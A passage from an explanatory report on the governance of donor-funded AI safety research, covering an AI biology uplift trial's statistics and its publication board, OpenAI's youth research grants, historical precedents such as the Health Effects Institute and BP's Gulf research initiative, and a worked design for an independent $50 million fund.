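| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core completion the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
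| Core completion that experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The difference in core completion was far from statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been only 73%. Reliably detecting a doubling would have taken more than 600 participants, about four times as many as the trial had.

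The low statistical power seems to have been an honest mistake. The tasks were harder than the researchers expected, and outside forecasters also overestimated the success rates. A grant agreement could reserve money for a second group of participants, to be spent if overall completion in the first group falls below, say, 10%. No one would need to know which study arm had done better to apply that rule, so neither the funder nor the researchers could use it to get the result they wanted.

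### What the trial's safeguards prevented

The researchers registered the design and main outcome before participants started, so they couldn't later pick whichever outcome looked best. Otherwise, a team that wanted an alarming headline could have led with the results for people who attended nearly all the sessions. Among them, 79.7% of the AI group completed the cell-growing task, compared with 62.5% of the other group, a significant difference.

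An independent statistician assigned people to the groups using a public source of random numbers, so others could check the assignment for tampering. The investigators and analysts didn't know who was in which group. Two coordinators knew the assignments and collected the samples, but had no part in designing the study or assessing the results.

Blinding mattered because the researchers changed some of the rules during the study. After the sessions ended, they lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have known which group it would help.

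These are strong protections against bias in the data. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the study, but the funders had no authority over its design or conduct. However, none of these measures could guarantee that the results would be published.

### The funders' seats on the advisory board

An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security made that decision. The board advised on the design, considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorized publication. Hong and colleagues disclose that the FMF and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on it.

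Before the results were in, the Frontier Model Forum described this body as an "independent advisory board" that would review all the results and decide whether and when to release them. The board included two funder representatives, so it was not independent of the funders, although most of its members may well have been.

A seat's power depends on the board's size and voting rules. A member with one vote in nine can block a paper only if the board requires consensus. Even without a vote, a representative can learn the results early, argue for a delay or suggest gentler wording. The FMF's seat matters more than Sentinel Bio's for judging developer influence, because the FMF's members made the models in the trial. Sentinel Bio may have had the opposite interest, since a finding that AI helps novices would make its work look more urgent.

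There is no evidence that either representative misused the position. The paper came out six months after the last session, which is not a suspicious delay for a trial of this size.

Some review before publication was justified. If AI had tripled the success rate, a paper that included the most useful prompts could have helped someone with bad intentions. A list of the steps where novices got stuck could also be risky. But the most dangerous result to publish would also have been the most embarrassing one for the developers. If a funder's representative had opposed publication, outsiders couldn't have told whether the reasons were safety, commercial or both.

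A better clause would separate the main result from the dangerous details. Before the trial starts, the funders would agree that the researchers will publish each group's completion rate by a fixed date, whatever the results. The board could then remove prompts, protocols and other details, giving a written reason for each cut. Funder representatives could explain a hazard to the board but would leave before it decided. In the rare case that even the main result is too dangerous to publish, the board could send it to a government safety institute and announce that it had done so.

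### A null result that suits the donors

The trial found no significant evidence that developers' models help novices make a virus. This result was convenient for developers, who could quote it to argue against costly safeguards.

Dismissing the result for that reason would be wrong. The trial used models with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off, which made it more likely to find that AI helps. The trial was also blinded and its outcome was registered, so it is hard to see how the funders could have produced a false null result.

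But the result doesn't rule out that AI helped. The data on core completion fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Modest help is therefore more likely than none. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so it is poor evidence about the risk today.

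The funders' role in publication matters most when readers combine the results of several studies. Suppose funders pay for five trials, three find little effect and two find a large one, and the board withholds those two as hazardous. Readers would see only the three reassuring papers, even if the researchers did every trial perfectly. The FMF reduced this danger by announcing the trial in advance, because people would have noticed if the results never appeared. Funders could announce every hazardous study in advance at almost no cost.

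When a null result suits a donor, readers learn more from the range of effects it rules out than from the headline. It also helps to know whether the researchers had committed to publishing the opposite result. This trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but the board's approval of a reassuring paper is little evidence of what it would have done with an alarming one.

### OpenAI's promises on research about young people

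OpenAI has funded two programs on young people and AI under very different terms. It made the stronger promises in November 2026, when it pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. The network belongs to a coalition of governments, UN agencies, technology companies and child welfare experts, which began work in Geneva in July, according to Global Issues' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026).

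OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* says the promises that research teams will control their conclusions and publish negative findings are part of a charter the company signed that week at the Paris Peace Forum. This is better than a promise from OpenAI alone, because other signatories can complain if a company breaks it. The Élysée, the French president's office, published the charter as *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), with annexes on how the research program works and communicates its results.

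The two promises cover only part of what a grant agreement should. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention data access, prior review or termination, or name the teams, an administrator or a timetable. With no deadline, a finding could stay unpublished for years without anyone breaking the promise. OpenAI also says its money will support tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. This is useful, but the Meta studies show that researchers' control over their conclusions is worth less if a company controls the data behind them.

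Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) had offered up to $5 million for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. This brings OpenAI's cash programs for 2026 to as much as $17.5 million, or almost four hours of the company's revenue.

| | Children's research network | Teen research grants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's money | $2 million | Up to $5 million |
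| Who chooses the projects | Not stated in the announcement | OpenAI's panel of internal experts and advisors |
| Publication | Promised, including negative results | Encouraged but not required |
| Reports to OpenAI | Not stated in the announcement | Interim update and final report |

The teen grants have some good features. The topics include how outcomes vary with the time young people spend using AI, which OpenAI's mental health call didn't directly cover and which could produce findings that are bad for the company. Reviewers are supposed to consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favor AI companies, and applicants must disclose conflicts of interest. But reviewers also consider how well a project complements OpenAI's own research agenda, and they may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT.

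The publication term is the weak version from the first table. A grantee who finds that ChatGPT harms teenagers may publish, but one who would rather not upset OpenAI can send a final report only to the company. OpenAI can also require winners to sign a grant agreement, which isn't part of the call and may contain other important terms.

Winners must also send OpenAI an update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings "where appropriate". Early notice could protect teenagers if a study uncovers a serious danger that the company can fix. But it also gives OpenAI time to prepare a response before anyone else sees the evidence, and early results can be wrong. OpenAI planned to notify winners by November 13, so some may still be negotiating. They could offer to report serious risks immediately and otherwise limit the update to progress, such as the number of participants recruited.

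## Designing a fund that its donors cannot steer

Strong grant terms protect researchers who have already won a grant, but not those whose topic was missing from the call or whose proposal lost because a reviewer had ties to the donor. Those outcomes depend on the fund's own rules, which the donors usually settle before any researcher hears about the fund.

### Six choices and what they cost

The founders of a fund have to decide who will hold the money. If a donor keeps it and pays the bills as they arrive, the donor can stop paying when it dislikes the work, whatever else it has promised. Paying everything to a separate charity at the start removes that threat. But the donor then has little remedy if the charity spends the money badly, so some donors will give less or nothing.

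Donors can appoint the board themselves, share the appointments with a body that has different interests, or leave them to an outsider such as a national academy of sciences. The power to remove members matters as much as the power to appoint them, because members have a reason to avoid displeasing whoever can remove them. Outside appointments take months, and the resulting board may know less about frontier models.

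Whoever writes the agenda needs to know which questions developers have already answered. Developers can supply that information without having a vote, for example in written comments that the fund publishes. But a company won't describe its secret research in public, so the board will learn less than it would from private advice.

Outside reviewers add cost and often months of delay. A fund also can't exclude everyone who has ever taken company money, since about half of the computer scientists with known funding histories at four leading universities had done so. A rule that covers only recent ties leaves more experts eligible.

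A promise of several years' funding lets a research group hire people and publish bad news without worrying about next year's budget. The donor then has less flexibility if the field changes or the donor runs short of money. The fund can still stop a failing project, as long as its board, rather than the donor, makes that decision.

The last choice is what to publish. Naming the winners, amounts, reviewers and results takes very little effort, but reviewers may be less frank if applicants know who wrote which review. A fund can avoid this by publishing one list of reviewers without saying who wrote which review.

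One bad design choice can let donors steer a fund that is otherwise well designed. A board of independent scientists has little freedom if it must ask the donor for money every year. A good administrator doesn't protect the fund if the donors' trade association can take over its role, as happened with the AI Safety Fund.

### The Health Effects Institute

The oldest working model is the Health Effects Institute, an independent nonprofit that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry fund jointly. In the late 1970s, the head of the EPA and the chief executives of vehicle companies were looking for a better way to produce research on vehicle exhaust that both sides could trust, and the institute was founded in 1980 as a result.

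According to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*, the two sides typically contribute balanced amounts. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors agree on the board. The board then appoints two committees without asking the sponsors:

- The Research Committee chooses all the studies through competition.
- The Review Committee examines the finished work and writes a commentary on it.

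The separation matters because people who picked a study and guided it for three years will tend to defend it. The Alignment Project separates these roles when it selects proposals, while the Health Effects Institute does so when it judges results. The institute publishes every study's full findings, positive or negative, with commentary on their strengths and limitations and a summary for non-scientists.

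HEI Energy, a newer program on oil and gas development, copies this structure. Its research committee also writes the calls for proposals, so the sponsors don't set the questions directly.

The institute's best-known test came in the 1990s. A Harvard study of six cities and another study that used American Cancer Society data had linked fine particles in the air to earlier death. Industry groups wanted the raw data, which included confidential health records. Harvard gave the data to a team the institute had selected, and in 2000 the team reported that the original findings held up. That result supported tighter air standards, which the institute's industry sponsors had reason to oppose.

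Congress has also had its investigators, the GAO, audit the arrangement. *Air Quality Standards* (1986) examined the institute's controls, the credibility of its research and whether it had reduced disputes. The EPA then shared the institute's costs with 24 vehicle and engine makers.

Two features would be hard to reproduce for AI. The EPA regulates vehicle makers, so the sponsors had different interests and each had a reason to watch the other. A government that mainly wants its citizens to use more AI would be a weaker check on developers. Reviewing every result in full also takes time, and a study of an AI model may be out of date before the commentary appears. A fund could avoid this delay by letting researchers publish immediately and adding the commentary later.

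### BP and the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A month later BP, which owned most of the well, promised $500 million over ten years for research on the spill's effects. The program became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI). *From Disaster to Understanding*, a history of the initiative, traces it to a phone call from BP's chief scientist to Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation. Colwell became the first chair of GoMRI's board.

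BP started paying quickly and had distributed about $50 million, a tenth of the total, before it signed the contract that set up the independent board in March 2011. BP (2010) listed $40 million in early grants in September 2010, including $10 million each to the Florida Institute of Oceanography and the National Institutes of Health.

GoMRI's annotated *Master Research Agreement* (2015), the contract between BP and the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, shows exactly which powers BP kept as donor. The Alliance is a nonprofit whose members are the governors of the five Gulf states.

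| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Changes to the research themes | The board, if BP agreed |
| Text of each call for proposals | The board, if BP and the Alliance both approved |
| Winning proposals | The board alone, after peer review |
| Yearly renewal of each project | The board alone |
| Publication | The researchers, normally without approval from BP or the Alliance |
| Payment | BP, one quarter at a time |
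| Ending the arrangement | BP, if it had certain concerns and the Alliance didn't resolve them in 90 days |

BP and the Alliance each appointed 10 of the 20 board members. All had to be recognized researchers, and none could be a BP employee or a political appointee. Board members could not apply for grants, although their universities could. Grantees had to certify that they had designed their projects without any suggestion from BP.

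These are good rules for keeping a donor away from the choice of winners, but BP's power to remove board members weakened them. BP could dismiss any of its ten appointees at any time without giving a reason. Unless the board reached a consensus, a decision needed two-thirds of all members, or 14 of 20, so any seven could block a project. If seven of BP's appointees worried about keeping their seats, BP could influence decisions without winning a vote. Nothing in the contract shows that this happened, and prominent scientists don't usually need a board seat badly enough to vote the way a company wants.

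The donor had more control over the agenda. The initiative's five themes covered where the oil went, how it broke down, its effects on wildlife and habitats, its effects on public health, and technology for dealing with spills. Several of these could produce findings that hurt BP, but none covered why wells blow out or how a company could prevent it. That may have been reasonable, since official investigators were already studying the cause. Still, gaps like this are worth looking for when a donor has to approve the call for proposals.

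BP could see more of the work than the public could. The contract let BP and the Alliance inspect grantees' research records and data. At the time, BP faced claims for environmental damage, and some grantees might also have been working on the official damage assessment. BP promised not to use its contract rights to influence those researchers. The Alliance guaranteed that its own role would not bring the program under state open-records or open-meetings laws. An early version of the contract also barred grantees from accepting, without BP's consent, money that would expose their research to freedom-of-information requests. BP later waived that clause, according to GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement* web page.

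BP also held the money until shortly before each quarter. If the board did not award part of a year's budget, BP no longer had to spend that part through the initiative and could design another process after consulting the board. This rule encourages a board to spend on time, but it also penalizes a board that turns down weak proposals.

Criminal settlements after the same spill required BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, to pay $500 million between 2013 and 2018 for a second program, at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The National Academies' *Who We Are* describes the money as a 30-year endowment. The companies have no quarterly payments to withhold, and the program's subjects include the safety of offshore oil systems, which the initiative's themes left out. But the program was slower to start. According to the National Academies, an advisory group began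 planning its strategy in the summer of 2013, three years after BP's first grants. That is a serious delay after a spill, when scientists need samples before the oil disperses.

### Three designs that failed

The tobacco industry's research council, whose choice of topics kept attention away from smoking, had a scientific advisory board with respected members. But the companies also paid for "special projects" that their lawyers approved and the advisory board didn't review. Some of these projects supported scientists who could help the companies in court. A fund can avoid creating such a second route to the money by sending every research payment through the same review and publishing all of them, including those for small contracts and travel.

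The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World began in 2017 with a pledge of about $80 million a year for 12 years from one donor, the cigarette company Philip Morris International. It was legally separate from the company and, under its rules, independent. But its mission was to help smokers quit or switch to less harmful products, and Philip Morris was selling a heated tobacco device as such a product. The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation, and the deans of 17 public health schools in the US and Canada said they wouldn't take its money.

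The foundation's subject was reasonable to study, because many smokers can't quit and a safer substitute could save lives. The mistake was relying on a single donor whose sales depended on the findings. The donor's 12-year pledge didn't protect the foundation either, since the two sides agreed to reduce the payments in 2020 and ended the arrangement in 2023 with a final payment. A long pledge offers much less protection if the recipient has no other income and the donor can ask to renegotiate it.

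Social Science One, the earlier Facebook project in which academics waited almost two years for data, had the opposite design. Charities paid for the research and academics chose the projects. Facebook had no right to approve the papers and only had to provide data on how people shared links. The company then argued that privacy law and the risk of identifying users prevented it from releasing what the researchers expected. In August 2019 the charities said they would wind down their support if Facebook did not deliver the data by the end of September.

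Facebook's concern about privacy was reasonable. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over an outside researcher's misuse of Facebook users' data, had broken only a month before the project began. But the organizers had awarded grants before they had the data, and they had no way to make Facebook deliver it on time. Independent money was of little use while the company held what researchers needed most. The same could happen to an AI safety fund that promises access to a model's internals. The fund should secure that access before it invites proposals, and the agreement should make the developer pay the researchers' salaries during any delay it causes.

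### Britain's gambling levy

All of these funds needed a willing donor, but Britain has tried compulsion. It used to require gambling companies to give something each year toward research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but they could choose the amount, and some gave token sums. Much of the money went to one charity, GambleAware, which critics considered too dependent on the industry.

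On April 6, 2025, a statutory levy replaced these donations. Companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from customers after paying out winnings, and the top rate applies to most online gambling. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the money. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, mainly through UK Research and Innovation. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, including about £20 million for research.

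The levy is the most independent arrangement described here, because a company can't reduce its payment when it dislikes a study, and researchers apply to a body that has funded science for years. But research income rises when people gamble more, so the system depends on the activity it studies. Ministers set the rates and the split, and the government also earns tax from gambling. The levy alone doesn't give researchers the companies' data on players, so they could meet the same obstacle as Social Science One.

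The change was also slow and disruptive. The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but they took 20 years to use it. Within months of the change, GambleAware announced that it would close.

### A levy for AI safety research

Several proposals for AI partly meet this goal. In 2023, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use, but the companies would still choose and control their share of the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, has argued for charging developers to help pay for AI regulation, which would support official oversight more than independent research.

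A British-style levy would raise a lot if a large country adopted it, since 0.1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is about $108 million a year. But a country can most easily charge companies for sales inside its borders. If Britain accounted for 5% of the two companies' revenue (an assumption), a 0.1% levy there would raise only $5.4 million a year, and raising $54 million would require a 1% levy.

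The objection that a levy would hold back the industry is weak at these rates, because a company that passed a 0.1% levy on to its customers would add ten cents to a $100 bill. A stronger objection is that it is hard to decide what the levy should apply to. Google's AI models now help sell its advertising, so nobody can say exactly how much of its revenue comes from AI. A levy on spending for large training runs would be more precise, but companies could move the training abroad.

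A fixed percentage also doesn't adjust to the number of good projects. AI revenue has grown much faster than the supply of safety researchers, so the administrator would need permission to carry money over from one year to the next. A ministry trying to attract AI companies may also not want research that embarrasses them.

The most serious objection to a levy is that developers might give outside researchers less access. They now provide credits, data and unusual permissions partly out of goodwill, and a company that pays a compulsory charge may feel it has done enough. A levy law would therefore have to require developers to provide access for approved research, and that duty is much harder to draft than a percentage charge. A levy would be worth the effort in the long run, but Britain took 20 years to introduce one on gambling, so nobody should delay designing a good voluntary fund in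 the hope of a levy.

### The Simons Foundation's mathematics program

The Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics and science, runs the grants in a recent program backed by OpenAI and Anthropic. On October 15, 2026, the foundation announced the $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field (Simons Foundation, 2026). All three organizations are contributing a mix of money and resources.

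Nine days before the pledge, OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, and it withdrew three the day after publication because of a sign error. *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish news report, describes the pledge as an attempt to placate angry mathematicians, some of whom had accused the company of plagiarism over its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI denies having seen the work it was accused of plagiarizing. The Association for Human Mathematics said, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026).

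OpenAI pledged $5 million. Anthropic's share is less certain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) found no separate amounts for Anthropic or the foundation in the announcements. A month later, 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026) put Anthropic's support at $5 million in money, computing and access to Claude. If that is right, the foundation is supplying the other $5 million of the $15 million total, not all of which is cash.

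The money will pay for workshops, conferences and research programs where mathematicians check AI-produced results, work out how the proofs function and develop standards for reviewing them. This isn't safety research in the usual sense, and a tally of safety grants should leave it out. But like OpenAI's Superalignment grants, it addresses how people can check work they can't easily follow. 凤凰网 reports that only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with material that a computer can check. It also reports that Justin Solomon of MIT gave up on the Navier–Stokes proof in its opening pages.

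The foundation is a good choice to administer the program. It has supported mathematics for decades, including the development of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It has its own money, so it would survive if both companies left. It will also choose the projects from proposals itself, rather than leaving that to a company's staff.

The coverage leaves unclear who the reviewers are and whether the companies can comment on proposals, and OpenAI hadn't given a date for the workshops. The companies will provide the models and computing directly, so they could withdraw them. The agenda suits both donors, since they need mathematicians to check and use what their models produce.

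OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study before the October release and drew on the group's public recommendations. Because the recommendations are public, anyone can compare them with what OpenAI did. That is a useful feature for a research fund to copy, although the group doesn't control any grants.

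Funding work the donors might dislike, such as a study of how AI companies credit the mathematicians whose ideas their models use, would be stronger evidence that the program is independent. If the first list of grants included no such work, that would prove little, because perhaps nobody proposed any. The foundation could help readers judge by publishing the topics of the proposals it rejected.

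### A worked design for a $50 million fund

Suppose four developers want to give $50 million in cash for safety research over five years and are willing to give up control. The sum is tiny next to their revenue, so the main obstacle would be control rather than cost.

The developers should pay the full sum to a new charity before it opens its first call for proposals. Under US tax rules, a charity with only four large donors would probably count as a private foundation. It would then face extra paperwork for grants to companies and foreign groups, but outsiders could see its large donors and all its grants in its yearly tax return, Form 990-PF, which is public.

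| Use | Sum |
|---|---|
| Research grants | $40 million |
| Staff, board, reviewers and audits | $4 million |
| Model access and computing for grantees | $2 million |
| Repeating important studies | $2 million |
| Reserve | $2 million |

A grant budget of $40 million would pay for 100 grants of $400,000, the AI Safety Fund's average. The board would award $10 million in the first year and $15 million in each of the next two, so that it can learn from a smaller first round. It would set aside the full amount of each grant on the day it makes the award, so no later dispute could leave a researcher unpaid.

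The running costs allow for three staff at $180,000 each per year ($2.7 million over five years), nine part-time board members at $15,000 each per year ($675,000), and about $250,000 for audits and legal advice. Each round would also need three paid reviews for each of 80 finalists, which at $500 per review comes to $360,000 over three rounds. The total is just under $4 million. The reserve would cover another two and a half years at the same rate, enough time to find a new administrator or finish late projects.

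The $2 million for model access comes to $20,000 per grant. Grantees would buy the access themselves, from any developer they like, so they would have no developer credits to lose. The charity would also avoid the strict US rules on dealings between a private foundation and its main donors. Any interest the fund earns, perhaps $5 million at 4% on an average balance of $25 million, would go into the last round.

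A national academy of sciences, a public research funder and a consumer organization would each appoint three of the board's nine members, and at least five members would need experience in machine learning. Before the board takes office, each donor could object to one nominee if it publishes its reasons. After that, donors would have no role in appointing or removing members. Decisions would need five votes, so the three members from any one body could neither pass nor block a grant on their own.

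**Conflict rules.** Board members and staff could not hold shares in an AI developer, except through broad index funds, and could not take a job with a donor until a year after leaving the fund. They and the reviewers would declare any pay, grants or credits from a developer in the past three years, and any joint papers or discussions about a job with one in that time. A reviewer with a tie to a donor could still judge a proof about training methods, but not a study of that donor's products.

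**Agenda.** The board would publish a draft call for proposals and give everyone, including donors, three weeks to comment in writing. It would then publish the comments and its replies. With the final call, it would list the findings that would hurt the donors most and, for each one, the topic under which researchers could propose to look for it. The board would reserve a quarter of the grant money for subjects the call doesn't mention.

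As at the Health Effects Institute, the fund would have one committee to choose projects and another to comment on the results. Applicants would agree to let an outside auditor read their proposals. Each year the auditor would read 20 randomly chosen rejected proposals and every finalist proposal about a donor's products, then report whether any was rejected for reasons that don't appear in the reviews.

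The first call would open a month after the money arrives. Applicants would have two months, and the board would announce the awards three months later, in month 6. Further awards would follow in months 18 and 30. Grants would last up to two years, with six more months for the final reports, so all the results would be public by month 60.

| Part of the design | What the fund publishes, and when | How an outsider can check it |
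|---|---|---|
| Payment by donors | Bank confirmation and the signed agreement, before the first call | Find each donor's gift in the first Form 990-PF |
| Reserve | Audited accounts, six months after each year ends | Look for a separate $2 million line that doesn't shrink |
| Board | Bylaws, appointment letters and CVs, before the first call | Ask the three appointing bodies to confirm their choices |
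| Conflict rules | Declarations and recusals, with each list of awards | Compare ten people's CVs and papers with what they declared |
| Agenda | Draft call, comments and replies, with each final call | See which topics disappeared between the draft and the final version |
| Review | Reviewers' names and the auditor's report, once a year | Ask a few rejected applicants whether the report matches their reviews |
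| Awards | Recipient, amount and length, within 30 days | Add up the list and compare it with the tax return |
| Results | A report on every project, within six months of its end | Count the reports and contact any grantee whose report is missing |

Donors would probably object most to paying everything at the start. As a reasonable compromise, they could pay half to the charity and half to an independent escrow agent, such as a bank, which would release the second half on a fixed date unless an auditor found fraud. The donors might also ask for one board seat to share their technical knowledge. The founders should instead offer them a non-voting adviser, who leaves before the board discusses individual proposals. If a donor will give only if it can approve the call for proposals, the fund should decline its money and start smaller with what the others give.
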